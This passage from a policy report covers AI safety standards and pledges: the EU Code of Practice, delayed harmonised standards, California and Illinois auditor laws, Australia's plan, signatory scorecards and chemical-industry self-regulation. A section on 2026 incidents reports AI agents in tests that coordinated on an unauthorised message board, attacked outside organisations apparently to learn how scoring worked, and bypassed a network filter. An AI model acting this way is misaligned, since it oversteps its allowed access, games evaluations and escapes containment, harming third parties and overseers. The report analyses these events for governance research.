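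Neither outcome shows which commenter was responsible. Outside evaluation stayed in the text despite opposition from a large trade association, which is some evidence that companies did not control the text. But the chairs may have favoured it from the start, in which case the groups that asked for it changed nothing. Fundamental rights partly returned to the text after lawmakers complained publicly and civil society applied pressure, and the Commission probably found the lawmakers harder to ignore.

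The Code also contains something close to the stop rule that California dropped. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises one of the Code's measures as a promise that decisions about developing, releasing and using a model will depend on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Under a second measure, developers assign responsibility for these risks at every level of the company. Developers still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company with lax criteria could follow this part of the Code and release a model that a stricter company would hold back, unless the AI Office objected to the criteria.

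### Who signed, and what signing brings

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that the Code had about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission has since updated its list, which names 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Meta (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). The list also includes Mistral AI and Cohere, but no Chinese developers.

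The number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's effect on frontier safety, because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are powerful enough to pose systemic risk. A telecoms company that signs has probably accepted duties on documentation and copyright but none on biological weapons.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), which suggests that it found the safety rules easier to accept than the rest.

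A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such a company must demonstrate compliance by other means, while signatories can expect more trust from the Commission because they are open about their methods. Signing therefore gives companies a cheaper and more predictable way to meet duties they already have. This is a weaker incentive than the presumption of conformity, but a much stronger one than California's SB 53 provides.

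The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026 the Commission had held its powers for only four months, which is too little time to learn whether signing protects a company in a real dispute, or whether Meta faces any consequences for refusing to sign.

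### Late standards and a postponed law

Harmonised standards follow a longer path.

1. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards organisations. It sent the AI request in May 2023 and asked for results by the end of April 2025.
2. JTC 21 drafts the standards.
3. The national standards bodies comment on each draft and vote on it in a public enquiry.
4. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a final vote, which the delayed AI standards may now skip.
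5. The Commission checks that the standard covers the legal requirements and cites it in the Official Journal.
6. A company that follows the standard then gets the presumption of conformity for the requirements that it covers.

The committee missed the April 2025 deadline for several reasons. It started work a year before the Act was final, so it had to draft standards while the Act was still changing. The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while existing management standards mostly help an organisation pursue its own goals, so the committee could not simply copy them. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 alone took up more than a year. Single drafts drew hundreds of comments, which added to the work, and people with other jobs did much of that work.

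Companies were due to meet the first high-risk duties in August 2026. Without standards, each company would have had to work out alone what the law required and then defend its answer to a regulator. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until standards were available, with final dates after which the duties would apply regardless. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026 to a delay until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as education and employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as machinery.

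A private committee's slow progress helped to postpone a public law. Companies therefore have an incentive to delay standards, which the usual accounts of capture leave out. If the duties cost a company €3 million a year, a 16-month postponement saves it €4 million, far more than it costs to send an employee to meetings to raise objections. There is no good evidence that companies stalled JTC 21 on purpose, and many of them wanted standards because uncertainty also costs them money.

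Fixed dates weaken the incentive to delay standards. Under the Commission's original plan, every extra month of drafting could have postponed companies' duties by another month, up to the final dates. Now a late standard mostly hurts the companies that would have used it. This holds only if companies believe the dates, and they will be harder to convince now that the legislature has moved a deadline once. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing. The Commission had that option in 2025 but asked for a postponement instead.

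### Private checkers in California and Illinois

While the European texts set out what companies should do, recent American state laws put more weight on who checks whether they have done it. California passed two such laws in September 2026, and Illinois passed one in July. The three laws differ in who approves the checkers, what standard the checkers apply and whether anyone has to hire them.

| | California, SB 813 | California, AB 1405 | Illinois, SB 315 |
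|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the checker | The state's Government Operations Agency | The same agency registers auditors and can remove them | No state body; the developer chooses |
| What standard applies | Methods that the checker proposes when it applies | Rules on the auditor's independence and honesty | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Must a developer hire one? | No | No, but an auditor needs to register before it does a covered audit | Yes, every year |
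| Key date | Criteria for checkers by January 2028 | Registration from January 2029 | First audits from January 2028 |

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the bill's successive versions, the first of which was much stronger than the later ones. Under that version, the state attorney general would have licensed private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody, its developer would have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning the court would have assumed the developer was careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Later versions dropped the presumption and created a state commission instead.

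By July 2026 that commission was to have seven members, including people from companies, universities, civil society and labour. It would have published standards for minimum compliance with the law and standards for safety well above that minimum. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists the organisation Fathom as the bill's sponsor, AI safety groups as supporters and technology trade associations as opponents. The final version removes both the commission and the requirement that the state write standards for testing models.

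The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), retains a system for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant submits the benchmarks, metrics and methods it wants to use. The agency judges its expertise and independence, taking existing standards into account, and can withdraw the designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor work. Working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will help identify standards and develop the criteria. A verification organization may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

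No developer has to use one of these organisations. In a court case about harm, an audit done under a standard identified through the law is relevant evidence but not conclusive. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework". BSA, a software trade association, argued that even this was premature because California had not decided which uses of AI need an audit or what an audit should examine. The objection has some force, since a state will find it hard to judge whether auditors are competent before anyone has decided what they should do. But waiting also has a drawback, because a legislature that does require audits will need qualified auditors at once.

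The changes to the bill illustrate a trade-off predicted in the theory section. The original presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The enacted law gives them much less reason to do either. The changes went in the direction the bill's opponents wanted, but the committee papers don't show whether the opponents' lobbying, the cost of a commission or doubts about the liability rule had the most effect.

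AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the enacted version, which bans unregistered people from selling covered audits from 2029, lets the public report misconduct and protects whistleblowers who work for auditors. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired later could still have a reason to be lenient, although a general rule against conflicts of interest may catch the worst cases.

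Of the two states, only Illinois requires audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state, after California and New York, to regulate large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must have technical experts in frontier safety, have no financial interest in the developer, and get access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. According to Latham & Watkins, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones.

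"Generally accepted auditing standards" is a term from financial auditing for rules on planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting the result. Those rules do not cover how to test whether a model could help somebody make a virus. The auditor also checks compliance with the statute, under which each developer writes its own safety framework. If a framework holds back any model that scores above 80 on a biology test, an auditor can check that the developer ran the test, recorded the score and obeyed the rule. The statute does not clearly require the auditor to judge whether 80 was a safe threshold.

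Anthropic has proposed that outside evaluators do more than audit compliance. Under its 2026 framework for regulating advanced AI, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an evaluator would examine the models themselves, give its own view of the risks and publish any disagreement with the developer's risk report. This would require evaluators with more skill and computing power than a compliance audit does.

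Investigators' need for computing power is already a problem for their independence. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR could hardly have done the work without such help. But an investigator that relies on the investigated company for its main tool is in a weak position if the company later provides less access, and neither state's rule against result-based fees prevents that.

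### Criteria for the checkers: the Appia Foundation

Both states have left room for others to write the technical criteria. One candidate is the Appia Foundation. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software projects, launched it in June with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; industrial companies such as Siemens and Ericsson; the testing company Nemko; and Armilla AI, which insures AI systems.

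Appia will write specifications that others can build certification schemes from, but it does not plan to certify anyone itself. Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Launches Appia Foundation To Standardize Assessment Frameworks* describes two layers of specifications. The first sets out requirements and guidance, drawing on international standards and established frameworks, and the second helps assessors check them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls this a "missing trust layer" that would let third parties check conformity and reuse the evidence.

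When a payments company builds an agent on a developer's model, its assessor can reuse the developer's existing evidence about the model and examine only what the company added. If testing the model costs $2 million and 50 customers build on it, one shared test saves $98 million compared with 50 separate ones. However, a mistake in the shared test affects all 50 customers, and none of them has much reason to look for it.

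Any member can join the working groups that write the specifications, as the Linux Foundation explains on Appia's site. The founding list has no consumer group, trade union or safety charity, although Appia plans an advisory body. Even so, its mix of companies is more promising than a body made up only of developers. Armilla, an insurer, has a direct interest in accurate assessments because insurers lose money if a weak test passes a dangerous product. A testing company's interest is less clear, because it earns fees from assessments whether they are strict or lax.

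Appia's specifications have no legal force of their own. They could gain some in Illinois if auditors treat them as "best practices", or in California if a verification organisation proposes them as its method and the agency agrees. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might compete for the same role. An auditor or developer could then choose between two sets of criteria, and may pick the cheaper one unless a state agency compares them.

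### Australia's plan for compulsory standards

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for every frontier AI company operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's account, lists six. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls at every stage of development and use
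- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework
- respond when standards and rules change

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government calls the rules the Australian AI Standards, but they would be law. In this report's terms, they are closer to a list of legal duties than a safety standard because they do not yet describe any repeatable test.

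The plan followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. A review of the incident made 18 recommendations, which the government accepted and released on the same day as the plan. All six duties also reflect recommendations that a parliamentary committee had sent to the prime minister on 12 October. The committee's recommendations appear to have become government policy in 29 days, but the incident had already given ministers a strong reason to act, and they might have announced something similar without the committee's letter.

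Piper Alderman points out that the announcement leaves the most difficult questions open. It does not define a frontier AI company or a serious risk, specify how fast "rapidly" is, explain what an independent evaluation involves, or give a starting date. Outside bodies could still influence these decisions. Defining a frontier AI company by computing power would cover different companies than defining it by revenue or by a model's capabilities, and a group with a workable definition ready has a good chance of being heard during the consultation.

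### Delegation and its critics

Every scheme described here except Australia's gives some decisions to unelected people. Supporters argue that these people have more expertise than legislators and can act faster. Few legislators could write a test for cyberattack capability, and the EU took about seven months, from November 2025 to June 2026, to approve an amendment best known for changing some dates. Senator McNerney made both points for SB 813 in the Assembly committee's analysis, arguing for standards from independent experts who could "nimbly adapt" to the technology.

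The European record supports the first reason better than the second. Thirteen experts produced the Code in a little over nine months, while JTC 21 was still working on its standards three years after the Commission requested them. Both groups were outside the legislature, so delegation alone does not explain the difference. The Code's drafters had fewer people to satisfy and did not have to win a vote. They also faced a credible threat that the Commission would write the rules if they failed.

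Critics reply that delegated texts settle political questions in technical language. Suppose a committee has to choose the highest acceptable yearly chance that a model contributes to a disaster killing 100,000 people. At one in 10,000 the expected toll is 10 deaths a year, and at one in 1,000 it is 100. Experts can estimate the chance for a given model, but technical expertise can't determine how many deaths the public should accept in return for the model's benefits. Gardhouse and colleagues also raise the more practical worry that industry involvement in standards and wide discretion for providers could weaken the limits on AI agents.

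The dispute over discrimination in the Code is a real example of this problem. Whether discrimination belongs with biological weapons on a list of compulsory risks depends partly on how models behave and partly on what the law is meant to protect. Lawmakers had a fair complaint when the drafters appeared to decide what it should protect for them. Benifei, who supports the Code, also said that progress on military AI and loss of control must come from public institutions and could not be left to business.

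It would be sensible for elected bodies to decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, and for experts to decide how to measure it. Illinois law does part of this by defining a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. But it lets each developer set the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need safeguards. The EU's Code likewise lets each signatory propose its own criteria for acceptable risk. Legislators and experts have both largely left the most important question, how much risk is acceptable, to the companies, although the usual objection to delegation is about leaving decisions to committees of experts.

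The division is not absolute, because choosing a method also involves judgement. A test of whether a model helps biology graduates will find less danger than a test with professional virologists if only the virologists can use the model's advice, and more danger if the virologists already know what it would tell them. Someone has to decide which group matters. Publishing the reasons for such choices would let outsiders dispute them, as would making the standards free to read. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest in access to the law could require the release of harmonised standards, which their publishers normally sell.

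Delegation also works better when the government can tell a good standard from a bad one. A regulator with less expertise than the Commission might have accepted ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. Benifei asked for the AI Office to have the resources to match the companies it supervises. California's agency will need some of the same expertise by 2028, when it has to decide whether an applicant's proposed tests are adequate.

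## Observed conduct: what companies do after they sign

Voluntary pledges offer the longest record of what frontier developers do after accepting a standard, because most of the laws described above took effect only recently or are not yet in force. That record begins in July 2023, when seven American companies made eight commitments to the White House. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

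### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company attacks its own models to find weaknesses and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point on a question if its own published documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the others.

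The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

This gap does not establish that the Forum improves its members' conduct, though the Forum does publish reports partly to help companies keep such commitments. A little of the gap comes from the scoring itself, because companies earn a point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, and most of those that earned it did so through the Forum. Removing that point would narrow the gap by only about two percentage points. More importantly, the Forum requires applicants to have a track record on safety, so its members might have scored well without it. All six members also signed in the first round. Inflection, the only other company in that round, scored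 37%, but one company is too few to separate the effect of membership from that of signing early.

Companies did best where they had other reasons to act. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which is also a form of advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The average for watermarking was 92%, but eight of the companies had nothing to mark because they made no models that produce audio or images.

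Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, which Wang and colleagues give as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in their text and full marks in their table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

Some of those ten may protect their weights well and say little about it for security reasons. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a low score can mean secrecy instead of a broken promise. Vague wording also made scores too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers are academics and have less at stake in the result than a campaign group would, but their method rewards disclosure, which is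 also one of their main recommendations.

### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because they required companies to publish a document, a safety framework, by February 2025. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had one by June 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine companies, also records one from xAI. At least seven of the 16 original signatories therefore published a framework, though not necessarily on time. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still had none in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The first section's count of twelve companies with frameworks suggests that some of the other seven signatories published one too, but that count isn't limited to the original 16.

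Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before they signed the Seoul pledge, so the pledge cannot be why they wrote them. It more plausibly prompted the frameworks that other companies published later.

The frameworks also differ in quality. A company could keep its promise to publish one with a document that would never stop a launch. The Index's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B− and xAI's a D. They complained that thresholds are rarely numerical, that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and that xAI's procedures don't link crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

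Zhipu also signed the Chinese industry alliance's commitments, which ask for a safety team but not for thresholds. According to the Index, Zhipu has a safety team but no published framework, as does Alibaba, which signed only the Chinese commitments. The Future of Life Institute attributes both companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, so the government may have produced this result without either pledge. Zhipu's record is also what one would expect if the Chinese commitments had affected it and the Seoul ones had not.

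### The AI Safety Index

The Index covers much more than pledges. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They used public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades. The highest possible score is 4.3.

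The table compares the results with those in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July.

| Company | Overall score, July 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | C− |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− |
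| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral AI | Not scored | 0.33 | F |

The average score of the seven companies that appeared in both editions rose from 1.40 to 1.47. That is a small change for a year when several of them signed the EU's code of practice and published fuller frameworks, although the two editions did not use exactly the same indicators.

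The grades measure how close a company comes to the reviewers' idea of good practice, and only three of the 37 indicators check a pledge to governments. The Index is therefore better evidence of how careful companies are than of whether they keep their pledges. It has the same weakness as the White House study, because the institute cannot verify what companies publish and has to assume official reports are true. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

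The Future of Life Institute has strong views on AI policy. It called for a pause in 2023 and promotes AI legislation in the United States and a new international agency to govern AI, according to its *Policy and Research*. One of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell, helped found IASEAI, which the institute has funded. Another, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, which is as much a political position as a safety practice.

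People with different views might well have given higher grades. The companies' ranking is more reliable, since the White House study also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta. But both studies favour companies that publish a lot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if one had been based on inspections inside the companies.

### The promise to pause

Whether a company keeps its own rules is a harder test than a scorecard, because a rule that is easy to follow when the company writes it can become burdensome as its models improve. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published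 roadmaps and risk reports, with outside reviews of the reports.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. This is the prisoner's dilemma described in the theory section. One of the Index's reviewers replied that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found weakened or dropped promises to pause at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which they called "moving the goalposts".

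Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but if company A promises to pause only when company B does, and B only when A does, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support a coordinated slowdown or pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that they would take part only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The companies' proposals don't specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

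The revisions are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, in which all four companies promised not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case. No one is responsible for deciding whether a revised framework still meets that promise, so a company can drop the most demanding part of its pledge and remain a listed signatory.

### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, two members of the Frontier Model Forum disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been learning how the evaluation was scored. On 30 July,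 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The pledges and scorecards above cover what to test for in much more detail than how to contain a test. The White House commitments include examining how models use tools and interact with other systems, but none of the 30 questions drawn from them covers whether a test is sealed off from the internet. The closest indicator in the AI Safety Index concerns technical controls on models that a company uses internally. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use but lets them choose the controls. The Index, whose evidence ends five weeks before the attack, had warned that companies were neglecting these risks. OpenAI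 had disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad internal use.

There is no public sign that the Forum's agreement to share warnings helped. Anthropic's first breach came about three months before OpenAI's. A prompt warning might have led OpenAI to check its own test environments, but Anthropic may not have discovered its breach before OpenAI's occurred. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

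State law might not have required a report either. California's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York's law shares, covers four events:

- tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

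A break-in that injures nobody could fit only the last of these with any ease, and lawyers could argue over whether it does.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Even so, on 20 September another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

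The two companies paused unilaterally, even though they had weakened their promises to pause. In this respect they behaved better than their rules required, probably more because of a public accident than because of any pledge.

### Two new pledges

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It should still be easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because it comes with the deadlines for auditors and internal controls described earlier.

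The Paris Call followed on 9 November, after a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France convened. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents its aim as advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the first signatories were:

- six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
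- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four civil society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri

The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and set up ways to shut them down. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that the signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a public repository. They also agreed to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, including loss of control. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability rules for large-scale harm.

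The Canadian technology news site BetaKit lists the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta among those that did not sign. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended the meeting, as did the leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the governments that endorsed the Call, but A Haber's list does not include it. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the EU had no official representative at the meeting, although it has the most developed rules on the subject.

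Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that such a statement would never work without regulators to follow it up. Mistral AI's record supports his view. It signed the Seoul commitments, had still published no framework two years later, and then signed the Paris Call.

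A public repository could help, if the signatories build it, by letting anyone see whose results are missing. The table shows which of the largest developers had signed each pledge at its launch or, for the 2023 commitments, in the following year.

| Company | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
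| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Even perfect compliance would not prove that a pledge changed anything, because companies can promise what they already do. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened with the White House commitments. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the next eight scored 45%, and the researchers hypothesize that the commitments fitted the early signatories' business practices better.

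Comparing signatories with other companies, before and after signing, can remove some of this effect. The two editions of the AI Safety Index allow a crude comparison of this kind for the EU's code of practice, because the first came out just before companies signed it. Seven companies appear in both editions. The average score of the four that signed the code's safety chapter (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) fell by 0.03, while the average of the other three (Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek) rose by 0.21. Taken literally, this comparison implies that signing lowered a company's score by 0.24.

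This comparison is weak evidence either for or against the code's effectiveness. xAI alone accounts for the fall in the signatories' average, which rose by 0.15 without it. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and xAI failed the area that contains them. The EU's law also binds companies that refused to sign, and the Commission could not yet enforce it when the institute collected its evidence.

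A better study would ask the same questions about documents from before and after a pledge, and would include practices that the pledge doesn't mention. For example, the White House commitments cover rewards for people who report flaws, but not protection for whistleblowers. Suppose the share of signatories offering such rewards rose by 30 percentage points, while the share with a public whistleblowing policy rose by 25. General growth in safety work would then explain most of the change, and the pledge might explain about 5 points. Each company serves as its own comparison, which helps because there are so few frontier developers.

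The pledges of autumn 2026 offer another chance to test whether signing changes conduct, because Google signed only the accord and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. If the accord influences its signatories, Google is likely to appoint an outside safety auditor before Microsoft does. If the Call does, Microsoft is likely to publish its test results in the common format before Google does. If both companies do both things at about the same time, a shared cause such as state law or fear of another incident is more likely. The comparison requires a record of what both companies were doing before the accord's first deadline on 31 December.

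## Measured effects of private standards in other industries

There are only about a dozen frontier developers, and they have been making pledges for only three years, so even a careful comparison of signatories with other companies can't show much about the pledges' effects. Regulators have kept records on thousands of chemical plants and stockbrokers for decades, and researchers have used those records to estimate the effects of private standards. In some cases, they found that the standards had no effect or made things worse.

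### Responsible Care without outside checks

The US chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The industry's reputation had suffered after the Bhopal disaster. Favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no emission limits. A company had to reduce its waste, for instance, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and the association expelled nobody in the programme's first decade. One of the association's board members described this approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

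King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions that plants had reported to a federal inventory from 1987 to 1996. The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because some chemicals are far more toxic than others, they weighted each one by the inverse of the smallest spill that requires an emergency report. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated each plant's relative emissions,

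$$RE_{it} = E_{it} - E^*_{it}$$

where $E_{it}$ is the weighted emissions of plant $i$ in year $t$, and $E^*_{it}$ is what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same narrow sector. A plant with a positive score is dirtier than its peers.

The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their sectors. From 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a model that compared each company with itself over time, so King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but they were more confident that it hadn't helped. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and anyone who looked only at that total could easily have credited the programme with the decline.

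King and Lenox's comparison of each company with itself over time has a weakness, because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* also criticises the production figures behind the comparison, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Their own method uses reasons for joining that have nothing to do with the plant under study. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. The researchers can use plants like that one to estimate the effect of membership, provided that cleaner methods don't spread from one Dow plant to another.

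Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated effect of membership was equal to three to four years of that decline. One possible explanation, which King and Lenox had already suggested, is that companies can point to their membership when they face complaints, and that outsiders find it harder to identify the worst polluters when every member has the same credential.

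In contrast, the same two economists estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. Both estimates suggest a benefit, but the first is more than four times the second, so it deserves some caution.

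The programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution, possibly because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while a steady release of solvent does neither. If that is the reason, a similar programme for frontier AI might do more to prevent conspicuous incidents than to stop risks that build up unnoticed, such as the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described.

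### Does certification help?

The association approved compulsory outside certification in 2002. Members had to obtain it from 2005, and all had to finish the first round by the end of 2007. This change is a useful test because existing members did not choose its timing.

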